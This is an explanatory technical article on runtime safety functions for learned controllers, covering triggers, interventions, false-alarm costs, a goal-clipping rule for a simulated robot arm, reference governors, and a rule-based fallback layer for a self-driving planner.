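# Runtime safety functions built from test failures, and what they cost in task success

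## What a safety function is and how its cost is counted

A safety function is a layer around a machine's controller that monitors the machine as it runs and changes its behavior when there is a risk of harm. In many newer robots, vehicles and aircraft, the controller is a learned policy, a program trained to map observations such as camera images and joint positions to actions such as motor commands. A learned policy may work well most of the time and still fail in ways its engineers did not foresee. They cannot find those failures by reading the trained network, and they cannot try every situation. They can, however, run a test campaign, in which they put the policy through a large sample of situations, often in simulation, and record how each run ends.

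Once tests have revealed a policy's failures, developers can retrain the policy, which takes time and requires new tests, or leave it unchanged and build a safety function from the test results. A safety function has a trigger, which determines when to act, and an intervention, which can be clipping an input, correcting an action, stopping, or handing over to a simpler fallback controller. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) sets out a research agenda along these lines, in which testing supplies the runtime layer with a list of failure modes and the thresholds for its monitor.

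### Where the term comes from

The term "safety function" predates learned policies. It comes from functional safety, the part of safety engineering covering equipment that must respond correctly to its inputs. The International Electrotechnical Commission's introduction to the field's basic standard, *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2005), uses an electric motor as an example. A sensor in the windings that cuts the power before the motor overheats counts as functional safety. Thicker insulation may protect against the same hazard, but it doesn't count because it doesn't respond to an input.

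The same introduction gives the example of a machine with a rotating blade under a hinged cover. A hazard analysis might show that lifting the cover by more than 5 mm must set off the brake, and that the blade must then stop within one second. These requirements define what the function does. Engineers decide separately how reliable it must be, based on how severe the injury could be and how often somebody lifts the cover. IEC (2022), a later overview, divides the hardware into a sensor, a logic solver and a final element such as a valve. The sensor and logic solver correspond to the trigger, and the final element corresponds to the intervention. The overview also grades reliability in four levels, from functions that cut the risk by a factor of 10 to 100 to functions that cut it by a factor of 10,000 to 100,000.

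A protective function can also fail by acting when nothing is wrong, which engineers call a spurious trip. The basic standard classes this as a "safe" failure because the plant normally ends up in a safe state. But Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Spurious Operation and Spurious Trips*, point out that spurious trips can still interrupt production, reduce operators' confidence in the system, and create hazards when the plant restarts. An airbag that inflates during normal driving can itself cause an accident. The process industry standard, IEC 61511, requires designers to specify a maximum spurious trip rate for every safety function, though Ye (2020), in *Deriving Spurious Trip Rate Formulae*, reports that safety engineers often ignore the requirement. Ye adds that operators may bypass a function that trips too often.

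Ye's example of two shutdown valves in one pipeline shows why reducing one kind of failure can increase the other. Either valve can stop the flow alone, so in an emergency the protection fails only if both valves stick open. But either valve can also close needlessly, so adding the second valve doubles the rate of spurious trips.

Researchers working on learned policies call a spurious trip a false alarm. It occurs when the trigger fires in a run or state that would have been safe without it. A missed failure is a harmful failure that the trigger does not catch.

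### Input, action or controller

A safety function can change what the policy receives. *Run-time Observation Interventions Make Vision-Language-Action Models More Visually Robust* (2024) presents *BYOVLA*, which does this for vision-language-action models, robot policies that take camera images and a written instruction and output motions. It looks for parts of the image that are irrelevant to the task but still affect the policy, and edits them before the policy receives the image. Without the editing, distracting objects cut task success by up to 40%. With it, the policies performed almost as well as normal.

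A safety function can also change the policy's actions. In *What Can One Sentence Fix?* (2026), a person watches a robot fail and describes the error in one sentence, which a language model turns into a small bias on the policy's actions, in one direction and for part of the run. After the experimenters moved the base of a real robot arm, this method raised success at picking and placing familiar objects from 10 to 30 runs out of 30. Two longer tasks stayed at 0 out of 30. A bias can correct how far or how hard the arm moves, but it cannot supply a target or a plan that the policy lacks.

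Both of those systems aim to complete the task. When the aim is to prevent harm, the usual rule is to change the main controller's command only as much as needed to keep the machine safe. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives this rule.

The remaining option is to change who is in control. *Comparing Run Time Assurance Approaches for Safe Spacecraft Docking* (2021) writes the switch as

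$$u_{\text{act}} = \begin{cases} u_{\text{des}} & \text{if the predicted next state lies in the safe set} \\ u_{\text{b}} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $u_{\text{des}}$ is the command from the main controller, $u_{\text{b}}$ the command from a verified backup, and $u_{\text{act}}$ the command that reaches the machine. The safe set contains the states from which the machine can still avoid harm, which is a stricter condition than not having come to harm yet. Hobbs and colleagues illustrate the gap with a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour. It has not hit anything, and no controller can save it. A trigger therefore has to fire while the intervention can still work.

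Hobbs and colleagues open with the case of an F-16 whose student pilot blacked out in a turn in May 2016. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds before an automatic system rolled the wings level and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The main controller was a human, but the mechanism would have worked the same way with a neural network in control. They use the name "run time assurance" only for layers that alter the controller's output, and treat devices that adjust the goal given to a controller as a related but separate architecture.

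### Success, task failure and harmful failure

O'Brien, Goble and colleagues (2019), in *Dependable Neural Networks for Safety Critical Tasks*, carried the term "safety function" over to a trained network; two of the four authors work at exida, a functional-safety firm. They sort every run into one of three outcomes:

- Success: the policy completes the task and does no harm.
- Task failure: the policy does not complete the task, and does no harm.
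- Harmful failure: the policy does harm, whether or not it completes the task.

The three are mutually exclusive, and their probabilities add up to one. These probabilities apply only to particular conditions. Testing conditions are the distribution of situations in the test campaign, operating conditions are the distribution in actual use, and any difference between the two is a distribution shift. It is hard to determine what a test result still guarantees after such a shift.

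A single success rate leaves out most of what matters for safety because it counts harmful and harmless failures alike. Two warehouse robots may both succeed in 90% of runs, but one fails by stopping in the aisle and the other by running into people. If a safety function turned every harmful failure into a harmless stop and never raised a false alarm, the success rate would stay the same, and the function would appear to do nothing. If it also stopped a few runs that would have succeeded, the rate would fall and the robot would appear worse, even though it no longer caused harm.

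### What sets off the trigger

Triggers differ in what they examine. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) built a trigger of each main kind for the same network, which finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft.

One trigger rejected an image if the aircraft was outside the declared operating limits for the intended approach, for example if it was banking by more than 10 degrees. Another measured brightness, saturation and two other simple properties of each image, and rejected unfamiliar images whose values were at the extremes of the training data. The last compared the network's internal signals with those it had produced when it was right. The network was wrong on about 20% of the test images.

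| Trigger | Errors missed (share of all images) | False alarms (share of all images) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20.2% | 0% |
| Declared operating limits | 15.6% | 15.9% |
| Unfamiliar inputs | 16.1% | 15.0% |
| The network's own behaviour | 16.2% | 6.6% |
| All three in series | 10.5% | 31.1% |

Each trigger caught a similar number of errors, and the errors were largely different, so the three together removed about half. But they also rejected nearly a third of all images even though the network had read them correctly. Dario and colleagues consider that loss of availability too high for safety-critical use.

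The trigger that monitors the network's behaviour had the fewest false alarms per error caught, fewer than two against more than three for the others, but it performed poorly on damaged images. Under mild random noise, the network got 31.9% of images wrong, and the trigger caught only 3.9 of those 31.9 percentage points. Noise that causes errors in a network can evidently also disrupt a monitor that uses the network's internal signals. The trigger for unfamiliar inputs caught all of the errors, but only because it rejected nearly every image, including the 68% that the network had got right.

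For robots that act over many seconds, the behaviour to check includes the sequence of actions. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) combines a fast check for inconsistent behaviour with a check on whether the task is progressing, and neither check needs examples of failure. If testing has produced such examples, developers can use them to draw a limit around the region where the policy failed or to train a detector.

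### A thousand runs

Suppose a policy has 900 successes, 50 task failures and 50 harmful failures in 1,000 test runs. The developers add a trigger that catches 49 of the 50 harmful runs and raises false alarms in 36 of the 900 successful ones.

If every alarm stops the robot, the 49 harmful runs and the 36 interrupted successes become task failures. The result is 864 successes, 135 task failures and 1 harmful failure. Success drops from 90% to 86.4%, and harm falls by a factor of 50. Taken only as a number, that reduction would be in the lowest of IEC's four levels.

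Even with a false-alarm rate of only 4%, 36 of the 85 alarms are false, because successful runs outnumber harmful ones by 18 to 1. If the policy itself were better, and only 5 runs in 1,000 were harmful, the same trigger would raise about 38 false alarms for every 5 correct ones.

If the trigger stays the same but the robot backs off and tries again instead of stopping, it completes the task safely in 40 of the 85 runs with an alarm. The totals are then 904 successes, 95 task failures and 1 harmful failure, which is more successes than with no safety function. The cost in task success therefore depends on both the trigger and the intervention, and the false-alarm rate alone does not determine it. O'Brien and colleagues do not expect safety functions to raise success in general, and a function that can only stop the machine cannot raise it.

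*RoboMonitor* (2026) describes an intervention that helps a robot recover from failures and complete its task. In 40 simulated sorting trials, the monitor detected 11 of 12 failures, the robot recovered from all 11, and it completed 39 trials. In 40 trials of a real packing task, the monitor detected 15 of 18 failures, the robot recovered from 13, and it completed 35 trials. Neither setting had any false recovery triggers, so these trials don't show how one would affect task success.

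The 40 completed runs in the example may overstate the intervention's benefit, though. Of the 85 runs with an alarm, 36 would have succeeded anyway, so the intervention may have rescued as few as four. Some failed runs also succeed by chance when repeated. *Does a Learned Corrector Beat a Simple Retreat?* (2026) took runs in which a robot policy had failed on a hammering task and reran the unaided policy from the same starting conditions. The policy succeeded in 43.2% of them, compared with 63.5% with the corrector on, so most of the apparent rescues didn't need the corrector. A much simpler function, which moved the arm back to an earlier position at a fixed time, did about as well as the learned corrector.

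Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026), in *RESCUE*, put a price on the choice of intervention. They tested monitors on two vision-language-action models in simulation, and counted cost in resets: one reset costs 1, and a typical successful run costs 0.1. If every alarm stops the run and starts a new one, the monitor pays for itself only while its false-alarm rate stays below

$$f^* = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{d\,c\,(T_f - t_d)}{\Delta + C_{\text{never}}}$$

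Here $p$ is the share of runs that fail, $d$ the share of failures the monitor catches, $c$ the cost of one time step, and $T_f - t_d$ the number of steps the monitor saves by stopping a failing run early. The denominator is the cost of interrupting a run that would have succeeded, where $\Delta$ is roughly the cost of the reset and $C_{\text{never}}$ is the expected cost of completing the task from a fresh start without a monitor. Even a detector that recognised every failure at the first step would break even at a false-alarm rate of only 2.0% to 3.3% of successful runs. One real monitor, which raised an alarm when the arm stopped making progress, had a break-even rate of 1.01% but raised false alarms in 7.25% of successful runs.

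When the researchers sent the same alarms to a short scripted recovery (pause, open the gripper if needed, retract), the excess cost fell by a factor of 3.1 to 13.4, but not enough to show that any monitor was better than none on the two main test sets. Recovery can also be less likely to succeed than carrying on. With one deliberately weakened policy, 51 of 87 failed runs contained a moment from which carrying on would probably have succeeded, while only 41 contained a moment from which the scripted recovery probably would have.

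These figures could change considerably if failures caused harm. All 262 failures in the study were task failures in which the run ran out of time, so stopping one early saves only time. If each failure the alarm prevented would also have caused a loss equal to about 0.6 resets, as a dropped glass might, the monitor with 7.25% false alarms would break even under the same formula.

### Moving the threshold

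Most triggers compute a score, say for how unfamiliar an image is, and fire when the score passes a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more harmful runs and interrupts more good ones. Suppose the trigger in the example has two other settings, and every alarm stops the robot:

| Threshold | Harmful runs caught | False alarms | Successes | Task failures | Harmful failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
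| High | 40 | 9 | 891 | 99 | 10 |
| Middle | 49 | 36 | 864 | 135 | 1 |
| Low | 50 | 120 | 780 | 220 | 0 |

Moving from the high to the middle setting prevents nine harmful failures and loses 27 successes, or three for each failure prevented. Moving from the middle to the low setting prevents one more failure and loses another 84 successes. Whether that last step is worthwhile depends on how serious the harm is, such as a scratched table or a crushed hand, which can't be determined from the trigger's properties. If only time is at stake, the best setting may be one that never raises an alarm. When Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues chose thresholds to minimise cost, five of eight combinations of monitor and intervention raised no alarms on new data.

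Developers usually calibrate the threshold by setting it on held-out data so that a stated error rate holds. That rate may not hold when the data change. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues aimed for 5% false alarms and got about 7% from the progress monitor on both main test sets, and 26.5% from a monitor that reads the policy's internal signals. *EgoOddball* (2026) found the same problem with a simple clock that fires once a run has lasted longer than 95% of the successful calibration runs. On a sorting task, the clock raised false alarms in 16.1% of the successful test runs, about three times the 5% its setting implies.

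## A simulated robot arm whose goal is clipped

O'Brien and colleagues built a safety function, a single line of arithmetic, to protect a small network that moves a simulated arm forward and backward along one axis. Three numbers describe every situation the arm can encounter, so the researchers could plot all of its failures on one chart and derive a rule from it.

### The arm, the obstacle and the rewards

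The arm starts at 0 inches and can extend to 50. An obstacle crosses from right to left at a constant speed, with its lower edge 25 inches from the arm's base, so the arm has to enter the obstacle's path to reach any goal beyond 25 inches. A run lasts 100 seconds unless a collision ends it early. Once a second the network moves the arm 5 inches forward or back, even after the arm has reached its goal.

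A scenario consists of the obstacle's speed (0 to 10 inches per second), the time it starts moving (0 to 10 seconds) and the goal (0 to 50 inches). A run succeeds if the arm reaches or passes the goal and never touches the obstacle. Harm here means a collision, including one after the arm has reached its goal.

The researchers trained the two-layer network by Q-learning, in which a network learns to estimate how much future reward each available move will bring. They adapted the code from a public tutorial. Each second the network receives the obstacle's position and speed, the arm's position and the goal, but not the time. The inputs include a little random noise to imitate imperfect sensors.

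| Event | Points |
|---|---|
| Reaching the goal | +30 |
| Colliding with the obstacle | −50 |
| Each move toward or away from the goal, until the arm reaches it | +5 or −5 |
| Each second below or in the obstacle's path, until the obstacle has passed | +2 or −2 |

The two large rewards put safety first, since the penalty for a collision is larger than the reward for reaching the goal. The small ones favor progress. A move toward the goal that also puts the arm in the obstacle's path earns 5 points and loses 2, for a net gain of 3. The researchers chose these values so that progress would count for more than a collision that might never happen.

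### Reading the rule off the tests

After training, the researchers froze the network and ran it in 100,000 scenarios, drawing each of the three numbers uniformly from its range. It succeeded in 90.35% of them. Another 4.18% were task failures and 5.47% were harmful failures.

The failures lay in two distinct regions. Task failures occurred only when the obstacle moved at 0.80 inches per second or less. The network had learned to wait for the obstacle to pass before moving forward, and a very slow obstacle left it too little time. Collisions occurred only when the goal was 38.47 inches or more. The safety function therefore limits the goal that the network receives:

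$$y_{\text{shown}} = \min(y,\; 38.47 - 0.5) = \min(y,\; 37.97)$$

Here $y$ is the true goal in inches, and 0.5 is a safety margin. O'Brien and colleagues don't explain its size, which matches the standard deviation of the noise on the goal. With uniform sampling, about 1,000 test runs would have had goals inside that half inch, and none of those runs ended in a collision.

The researchers then drew 100,000 new scenarios from the same distribution and ran the network with the clipped goal. They kept the same definition of success, so an arm with a true goal of 48 inches still had to reach 48 inches.

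| Outcome | Without the clip | With the clip | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 90.35% | 95.19% | +4.84 |
| Task failure | 4.18% | 4.81% | +0.63 |
| Harmful failure | 5.47% | 0.007% | −5.46 |

The number of runs with a collision fell from about 5,470 to 7, a factor of roughly 780, which the researchers give as 700. With only seven collisions, the true collision rate with the clip is uncertain by a factor of about two. Harm fell by 5.46 points, while success rose by about 4.84 points and task failure by about 0.63. These are net changes between two separate samples, so some runs that would have succeeded without the clip may have failed with it. The extra task failures probably involve slow obstacles and distant goals, where the arm used to collide and now waits until time runs out.

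In a 2022 doctoral thesis, O'Brien adds that the remaining collisions all occurred when the goal and the obstacle's speed were both at the upper limit of the simulated range, which was also the limit of what the network was trained on.

The trigger is a poor detector of collisions. It fires whenever the goal is above 37.97 inches, which happens in 24% of runs, but only 5.47% of runs would have ended in a collision, so more than three in four of its alarms are false. If the safety function had refused those goals instead of clipping them, it would have prevented the same collisions, but success could not have exceeded 76%. The false alarms reduce success so little here because the arm can still finish its task after its goal is clipped.

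### Why success rose

The robot reaches distant goals more often when it receives a nearer one, because the network does not stop at the goal it is given. In many test runs, the arm went as far forward as it could once the obstacle had passed. The goal mainly affected what the arm did before then. With a distant goal, the network sent the arm into the obstacle's path too soon. Clipping the goal made it wait, and the arm then usually continued past the clipped goal to the true one.

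In most of the scenarios that had ended in a collision, the arm had enough time to avoid the obstacle and still reach its goal, but the network got the timing wrong. O'Brien and colleagues attribute both kinds of failure to the network's lack of time as an input. With a very slow obstacle, for instance, the arm could have reached its goal well before the obstacle arrived, but the network had no input from which to learn that strategy. Adding time as an input might fix this, but it would require training and testing a new network.

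The researchers also argue that the right reward function is hard to find, while anyone can read and check a limit of 37.97 inches. They had set the penalty for a collision well above the reward for the goal, and the network still learned a bad trade-off between the two. They don't claim that no reward function could have solved the problem.

The gain in success depends heavily on the arm overshooting the goal it is shown. The arm moves in steps of 5 inches, so if the network had stopped it as soon as it passed that goal, it would have stopped at 40 inches with the clip. Every run with a true goal beyond 40 inches, a fifth of the total, would then have been a task failure. The clip would still have prevented harm, but success would have fallen to 80% or less. This fits the researchers' expectation that safety functions will not usually raise success. It also means that the rule is specific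 to this trained network. Retraining could change both the 38.47-inch threshold and the overshooting, so developers would have to run the tests again.

### Predicting results in new conditions

The 100,000 tests drew every scenario with equal probability, and no real workplace would do that. O'Brien and colleagues therefore also worked out how to predict the network's results under other operating conditions without running it there. They divide the range of scenarios into $D$ regions, take the share of harmful failures among the tests in each region, multiply it by the probability of meeting that region in operation, and add up the products:

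$$U^H_O \approx \sum_{d=1}^{D} p_O(r_d)\,\frac{h_d}{N_d}$$

$U^H_O$ is the predicted probability of a harmful failure in operating conditions $O$. For each region $r_d$, $p_O(r_d)$ is its probability in operation, $N_d$ is the number of tests that fell in it, and $h_d$ is the number of those tests that ended in harm. Replacing $h_d$ with the number of successes or task failures gives the other two predictions. For the arm, the researchers divided the range of each of the three numbers into ten equal parts, which made 1,000 boxes with about 100 tests in each.

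They checked the method on four sets of operating conditions, running 100,000 simulations for each. In all four, the obstacle's start time was uniformly distributed between 0 and 10 seconds.

| Conditions | Obstacle speed (inches per second) | Goal (inches) |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Uniform, 0 to 10 | Uniform, 0 to 50 |
| 1 | Uniform, 0 to 10 | Uniform, 0 to 30 |
| 2 | Uniform, 0 to 10 | Uniform, 30 to 50 |
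| 3 | Normal, mean 3, standard deviation 2 | Uniform, 30 to 50 |
| 4 | Normal, mean 3, standard deviation 2 | Normal, mean 35, standard deviation 10 |

Two of these predictions are simple enough to calculate by hand. No collision in the tests had a goal under 38.47 inches, so the predicted harm in conditions 1 is zero. In conditions 2, every goal lies between 30 and 50 inches, while 40% did in the tests. Each box in that range therefore counts 2.5 times as much as before, and the predicted share of harmful failures rises from 5.47% to 13.7%.

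The predictions came within 2 percentage points of the observed results for all three outcomes in all four conditions, but they were less accurate where the conditions included a normal distribution. This is probably partly because the formula uses the average result for each box, which is wrong if operating conditions fall mostly in one corner of the box. In conditions 3 and 4, the researchers set any negative speed to zero, so nearly 7% of runs had an obstacle that never moved, whereas the tests spread speeds in the slowest boxes evenly from 0 to 1 inch per second, including some above 0.80, the speed at which task failures stopped. The researchers note that finer boxes would improve the predictions.

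All of these predictions are for the network without its safety function. O'Brien and colleagues tested the clipped version only under the original uniform conditions, so its performance under the other four is unknown. An error of 2 percentage points, tolerable in a forecast of 13.7%, would also be far too large for predicting a harm rate of 0.007%.

### When three numbers are not enough

Both the rule and the formula rely on the three numbers describing a scenario completely. A camera image has no such description. Thousands of different pictures would all count as "a tree in the rain", and a network may interpret some of them correctly and others incorrectly. The number of regions also grows quickly with the number of variables. With ten slices per variable, three variables give 1,000 regions and six give a million. That is ten times the number of tests the researchers ran, so most regions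 would contain no tests and the formula could not use them.

The clip depended on two conditions that the formula did not require. First, one threshold on one variable happened to separate every collision from the rest of the chart. If collisions had depended on a combination of goal, speed and start time, the same clip would have either missed some of them or interfered with many more safe runs. Second, engineers could alter the dangerous variable, the goal, before it reached the network. This is unusual, and a safety function could not, for example, have slowed down the obstacle.

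In *Network Generalization Prediction for Safety Critical Tasks in Novel Operating Domains*, O'Brien, Medoff and colleagues (2021) extended the formula to images by describing them only roughly. For a network that detects pedestrians in street scenes, they started with nine features of each pedestrian or image, such as weather, time of day and the number of people in view. They ranked the features by how much each revealed about which pedestrians the network missed, subtracting any information it shared with features already chosen. Adding features makes the description more precise but leaves more combinations without tests. Using three features (brightness, the type of street and whether the pedestrian was in the road) gave the smallest prediction error on held-out test images. These three features defined 60 contexts.

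The network's detection rate varied from 47% to 87% across new conditions such as large groups at night. The predicted rates came within 2.5 points of the actual rates for pedestrians off the road and within 5 points for those in the road. The test images contained 11,169 pedestrians off the road and only 484 in it, so many contexts for people in the road had no tests. All the predictions for people in the road erred on the cautious side because the researchers counted every untested context as a certain miss.

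The predictions did not stay cautious for other cameras and cities. On two such datasets, they were off by about 10 points. On one of these, daytime images from German cities, the method overestimated how many pedestrians the network would find, which is the dangerous kind of error. The formula assumes that the network performs equally well in a given context wherever it operates, but a different camera can change its performance even when brightness and street type stay the same.

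In *Mapping DNN Embedding Manifolds for Network Generalization Prediction*, O'Brien, Bukowski and colleagues (2022) used the network's internal representation of each image instead of features chosen by people. They fitted a decision tree that divides this representation into regions according to whether the network had been right or wrong on the test images there. They could then predict performance in a new place from unlabeled images alone, by counting how many fell into each region. They assigned the outcome "unknown" to any image outside every tested region. This method was more accurate in seven of the nine comparisons where both methods could run.

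The thesis uses these regions to build a second safety function, which withholds the network's answer when an image falls in a region where the network was wrong on more than half of the test images. O'Brien scored the function with F1, which penalizes both letting wrong answers through and withholding correct ones. The function lowered the score in ten of 15 combinations of network and dataset. It did better where the network was weak, raising the score in four of the six cases where the network was wrong on at least 15% of images. The largest gain was for a skin cancer classifier, whose score rose from 0.741 to 0.822.

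The other two of the six cases involved large shifts, to night-time images and to images at a third of the resolution. Most of the network's errors there fell outside the tested regions, and the function let those images through because it treated "unknown" as correct. Withholding the answer on "unknown" would have caught more errors but also rejected more good answers. This choice did not arise for the robot arm because its tests covered the whole range of scenarios.

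### Reference governors

O'Brien and colleagues note that their clip resembles an older method from control engineering, the reference governor. *Reference and Command Governors for Systems with Constraints* (Garone, Di Cairano and Kolmanovsky, 2016) surveys the field. A reference governor changes the target, or reference, before it reaches a working controller, but only when the original target would lead the machine to break a limit, such as a maximum speed or motor force.

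At each time step $t$, the simplest version computes

$$v(t) = v(t-1) + \kappa(t)\,\bigl(r(t) - v(t-1)\bigr)$$

where $r(t)$ is the desired target, $v(t)$ is the target passed to the controller, and $\kappa(t)$ is a number between 0 and 1. The governor picks the largest $\kappa(t)$ that keeps the machine inside a safe set. This set contains each pair of target and machine state from which the machine would never break a limit if the target stayed constant forever. When $\kappa(t)=1$ the desired target passes through unchanged, and when $\kappa(t)=0$ the governor holds the previous target.

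The guarantee follows from the definition of the set. If holding the current target is safe now, it will still be safe one step later, so the governor always has a safe option. Garone and colleagues illustrate this with a controller that pushes an object along a line, with limits on the object's position, its speed and the force applied. A large change of target makes the controller exceed these limits when it runs alone, but with a governor the object moves at the limits for part of the way and still arrives. If a constant target can be reached safely, the governor passes it on unchanged after a finite time.

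The clip doesn't depend on where the arm or the obstacle is, so it continues to withhold the true goal after the obstacle has gone, when a governor would release it. The arm still reached its distant goals, but only because the network overshot.

However, the basic theory of governors requires two things that the researchers did not have: a mathematical model of the machine and its controller together, which provides the safe set, and a machine and controller that settle to a steady state for any constant target. The clip needed only a simulator and a count of collisions, so it could work with a network whose behavior nobody had modeled.

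Even with a model, the guarantee depends on the model staying the same. *Constraint Enforcement via Reference Governor in Dynamic Mode Adaptive Control* (2026) deals with a system that updates its model as new data arrive. A target that was safe under the old model may be unsafe under the new one, and then holding the previous target is no longer safe. The paper proposes letting the governor choose targets that do not lie between the previous target and the desired one.

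Engineers have also added governors to neural networks. *A safety governor for learning explicit MPC controllers from data* (2025) starts with a network trained to reproduce the commands of a controller that plans ahead by optimization. Because the network only approximates that controller, its commands could violate the machine's limits, so a governor checks each command against a safe set and changes it where necessary. This enforces the limits, but calculating the safe set still uses a known linear model of the machine.

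Liu, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Learning Reference Governor*, do without the model. Their example is a simulated fuel truck that can roll over when the liquid in a partly filled tank sloshes, an effect for which no accurate model suitable for use on the road exists. The governor changes the steering command. It allows a change only if the largest swing the change could cause is smaller than the distance to the rollover limit, and it learns the size of those swings from trial runs. Experiments alone could never cover every case, so Liu and colleagues add an assumption about how quickly the swing can vary:

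$$|D(z_1) - D(z_2)| \le L\,\lVert z_1 - z_2 \rVert^{1/\beta}$$

$D(z)$ is the largest swing in situation $z$, which combines the current command, the proposed change and the truck's state. $L$ and $\beta$ are constants that the engineers must know in advance. One trial then gives an upper bound on the swing in every similar situation, including untried ones. The governor learns more slowly but stays safe if the engineers set $L$ too high, but the guarantee no longer holds if they set it too low.

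An earlier version of this governor let the machine break its limits during training and adjusted itself until the violations stopped, much as O'Brien and colleagues let the arm collide in simulation and then moved its goal. Liu and colleagues consider that version suitable only where a violation is not catastrophic. The clip also has no counterpart to $L$, because the 100,000 tests don't limit how sharply the network's behavior might change between two tested goals. A half-inch margin covers the untested goals between them only if the change is gradual.

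## A rule-based fallback for a learned driving planner

The robot arm's goal separated dangerous situations from safe ones, but no single number does this in city traffic. Engineers can instead check each action the policy proposes, without changing its inputs. Vitelli, Chang and colleagues (2021) did this in *SafetyNet* for a learned driving planner at Level 5, a self-driving division of Toyota, and tested it on public streets in San Francisco.

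### The planner and the checks

A planner is the part of self-driving software that decides where the car should go over the next few seconds. This one receives the output of perception software rather than camera images. The perception software turns sensor data into a list of nearby road users, with their positions, sizes and types, and adds traffic lights and obstacles such as construction zones. A detailed map supplies the lanes, crosswalks and stop lines. A neural network uses all this and the intended route to produce a trajectory, a series of future positions with a speed, acceleration and curvature for each.

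The researchers trained the network to imitate 300 hours of expert human driving in Palo Alto and San Francisco. The planner's average error four seconds ahead fell from 2.52 meters with 5 hours of training data to 1.22 meters with 150 hours, but only to 1.18 meters with 300. Collisions in simulation fell slowly as the data grew, so the researchers added a layer of rules that checks every trajectory before the car follows it.

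| Check | A trajectory fails if it | Information used |
|---|---|---|
| Physical feasibility | exceeds limits on acceleration, curvature, or how abruptly either one changes | The car's measured limits |
| Traffic law | runs a stop sign or red light, violates the right of way, or leaves the drivable surface | The map and perceived traffic |
| Collision | overlaps another road user's predicted position, or comes too close in distance or time | Output of a prediction program |

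If a trajectory passes, the car follows it unchanged. If it fails any check, the layer generates a set of simpler trajectories along the lane, which hold a speed, keep a distance from the vehicle ahead or make an emergency stop. It puts these through the same checks and picks the acceptable one closest to the planner's original:

$$\tau = \underset{\tau^i}{\operatorname{argmin}}\;\lVert \bar{\tau} - \tau^i \rVert_2$$

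Here $\bar{\tau}$ is the planner's rejected trajectory and the $\tau^i$ are the candidates that passed. This follows the usual principle of changing the main controller's command as little as safety allows. Vitelli and colleagues argue that recognizing and replacing a bad trajectory takes far less engineering than writing rules for all of driving, because the fallback's rules don't have to balance comfort, progress and safety in every situation.

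### Fewer collisions and more passive driving

To measure the layer's effect, the researchers simulated 25-second scenes from 80 hours of driving kept out of the training data. The simulated car could depart from the human driver's path. Other road users could brake to avoid it but otherwise kept to their recorded paths.

| Events per 1,000 miles | Planner alone | With the rule layer | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
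| Collisions | 91.5 | 4.6 | −95% |
| Close calls | 74.5 | 45.0 | −40% |
| Discomfort braking | 312.8 | 24.2 | −92% |
| Passive driving | 213.9 | 277.0 | +29.5% |

A collision here means coming within 5 cm of a road user, an obstacle or the edge of the road. A close call means avoiding a collision but coming within 25 cm of another road user, within 1.5 seconds of hitting one, or less than a second behind one. Some prevented collisions probably became close calls, which would help explain why close calls fell less. Collisions and close calls together fell 70%, from 166.0 to 49.6 per 1,000 miles.

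Discomfort braking means the car's deceleration increases too abruptly. It declined partly by design, because the layer rejects trajectories whose acceleration changes too abruptly, and the researchers usually set the limits on those changes for comfort.

The last row shows that the layer made the car passive more often. The researchers counted a scene as passive if the simulated car was more than 5 meters per second (11 mph) slower than the human driver and had fallen behind the human's position. The layer added about 63 such events per 1,000 miles and removed about 87 collisions. Vitelli and colleagues call this a necessary trade-off but hope that a refined layer could avoid it. The planner was already passive without the layer, and more training data had stopped helping. The researchers suspect a known weakness of imitation learning, in which a network copies what drivers do without learning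 why they do it.

Passive driving is hard to classify as success, task failure or harmful failure. A slow car may still arrive, so most of these events are delays. On a real road, a car that slows for no visible reason may also be hit from behind, but this hazard would mostly not show up in the simulation because the simulated traffic brakes in time.

The layer also protected much weaker planners. Networks trained on less than 50 hours of driving were unstable on their own, but with the layer their rates of collision and other safety events stayed close to zero. The researchers conclude that a team could safely deploy an immature planner this way. However, some of those planners kept the car completely still, and the layer cannot correct this because it only rejects bad trajectories.

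Even with the layer, the simulated car had 4.6 collisions per 1,000 miles, or one every 217 miles. The true rate would probably be lower, because the simulation counts near-contact as a collision and doesn't let other drivers swerve. The figure is therefore better evidence of the layer's relative effect than of how safe the car was.

### The San Francisco test

The researchers then drove the system for more than 150 miles in downtown San Francisco, with safety drivers supervising. The planner merged, yielded to pedestrians and steered around parked cars. The fallback controlled the car for about 7.9% of the driving time.

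That figure doesn't measure how often the car was in danger, because the layer also takes over when a trajectory would be uncomfortable or illegal, and some of its interventions were presumably false alarms. The test was too short to confirm the reduction in collisions. At the simulated rates, 150 miles would produce about 14 collisions without the layer and 0.7 with it, so even a system with one collision every 217 miles would have about a 50% chance of completing the test without any.

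### What testing contributed

Most of SafetyNet's rules came from prior knowledge, whereas O'Brien and colleagues derived their threshold from the policy's failures. The limits on acceleration and steering did come from testing, but those tests measured what a real car could do, not the planner's mistakes. The legal checks restate traffic rules. Someone could have written the collision check before the planner ever drove, knowing only that cars shouldn't hit each other. Rules of this kind can catch failures that no test has yet revealed.

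Testing the planner mainly showed why it needed the layer. The researchers sorted the interventions in simulation by cause and found that the planner's trajectories most often left the drivable surface, touched another road user's predicted position, came too close to other road users, changed the steering too abruptly or touched a fixed obstacle. When they examined examples by hand, they found that the planner cut corners too closely. It also seemed to assume that all vehicles were about the same size, so it misjudged the room a bus needed. Near traffic lights it sometimes failed to yield to oncoming cars. The researchers traced this to their practice of artificially shifting the car's position during training, which was meant to teach the network to recover from unusual positions but also taught it some bad habits.

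The rules had already prevented every collision in these examples, so the sorting was more useful for improving the planner than the layer. The failures that got past the layer showed what the rules were missing.

### The failure the rules missed

In one simulated scene, the planner brought the car close to the line separating it from oncoming traffic. The trajectory passed every check because the layer had no rule about distance from a lane boundary. Then an oncoming vehicle suddenly changed speed. The layer switched to a fallback trajectory, but from that position the fallback could not keep a comfortable distance from the other vehicle.

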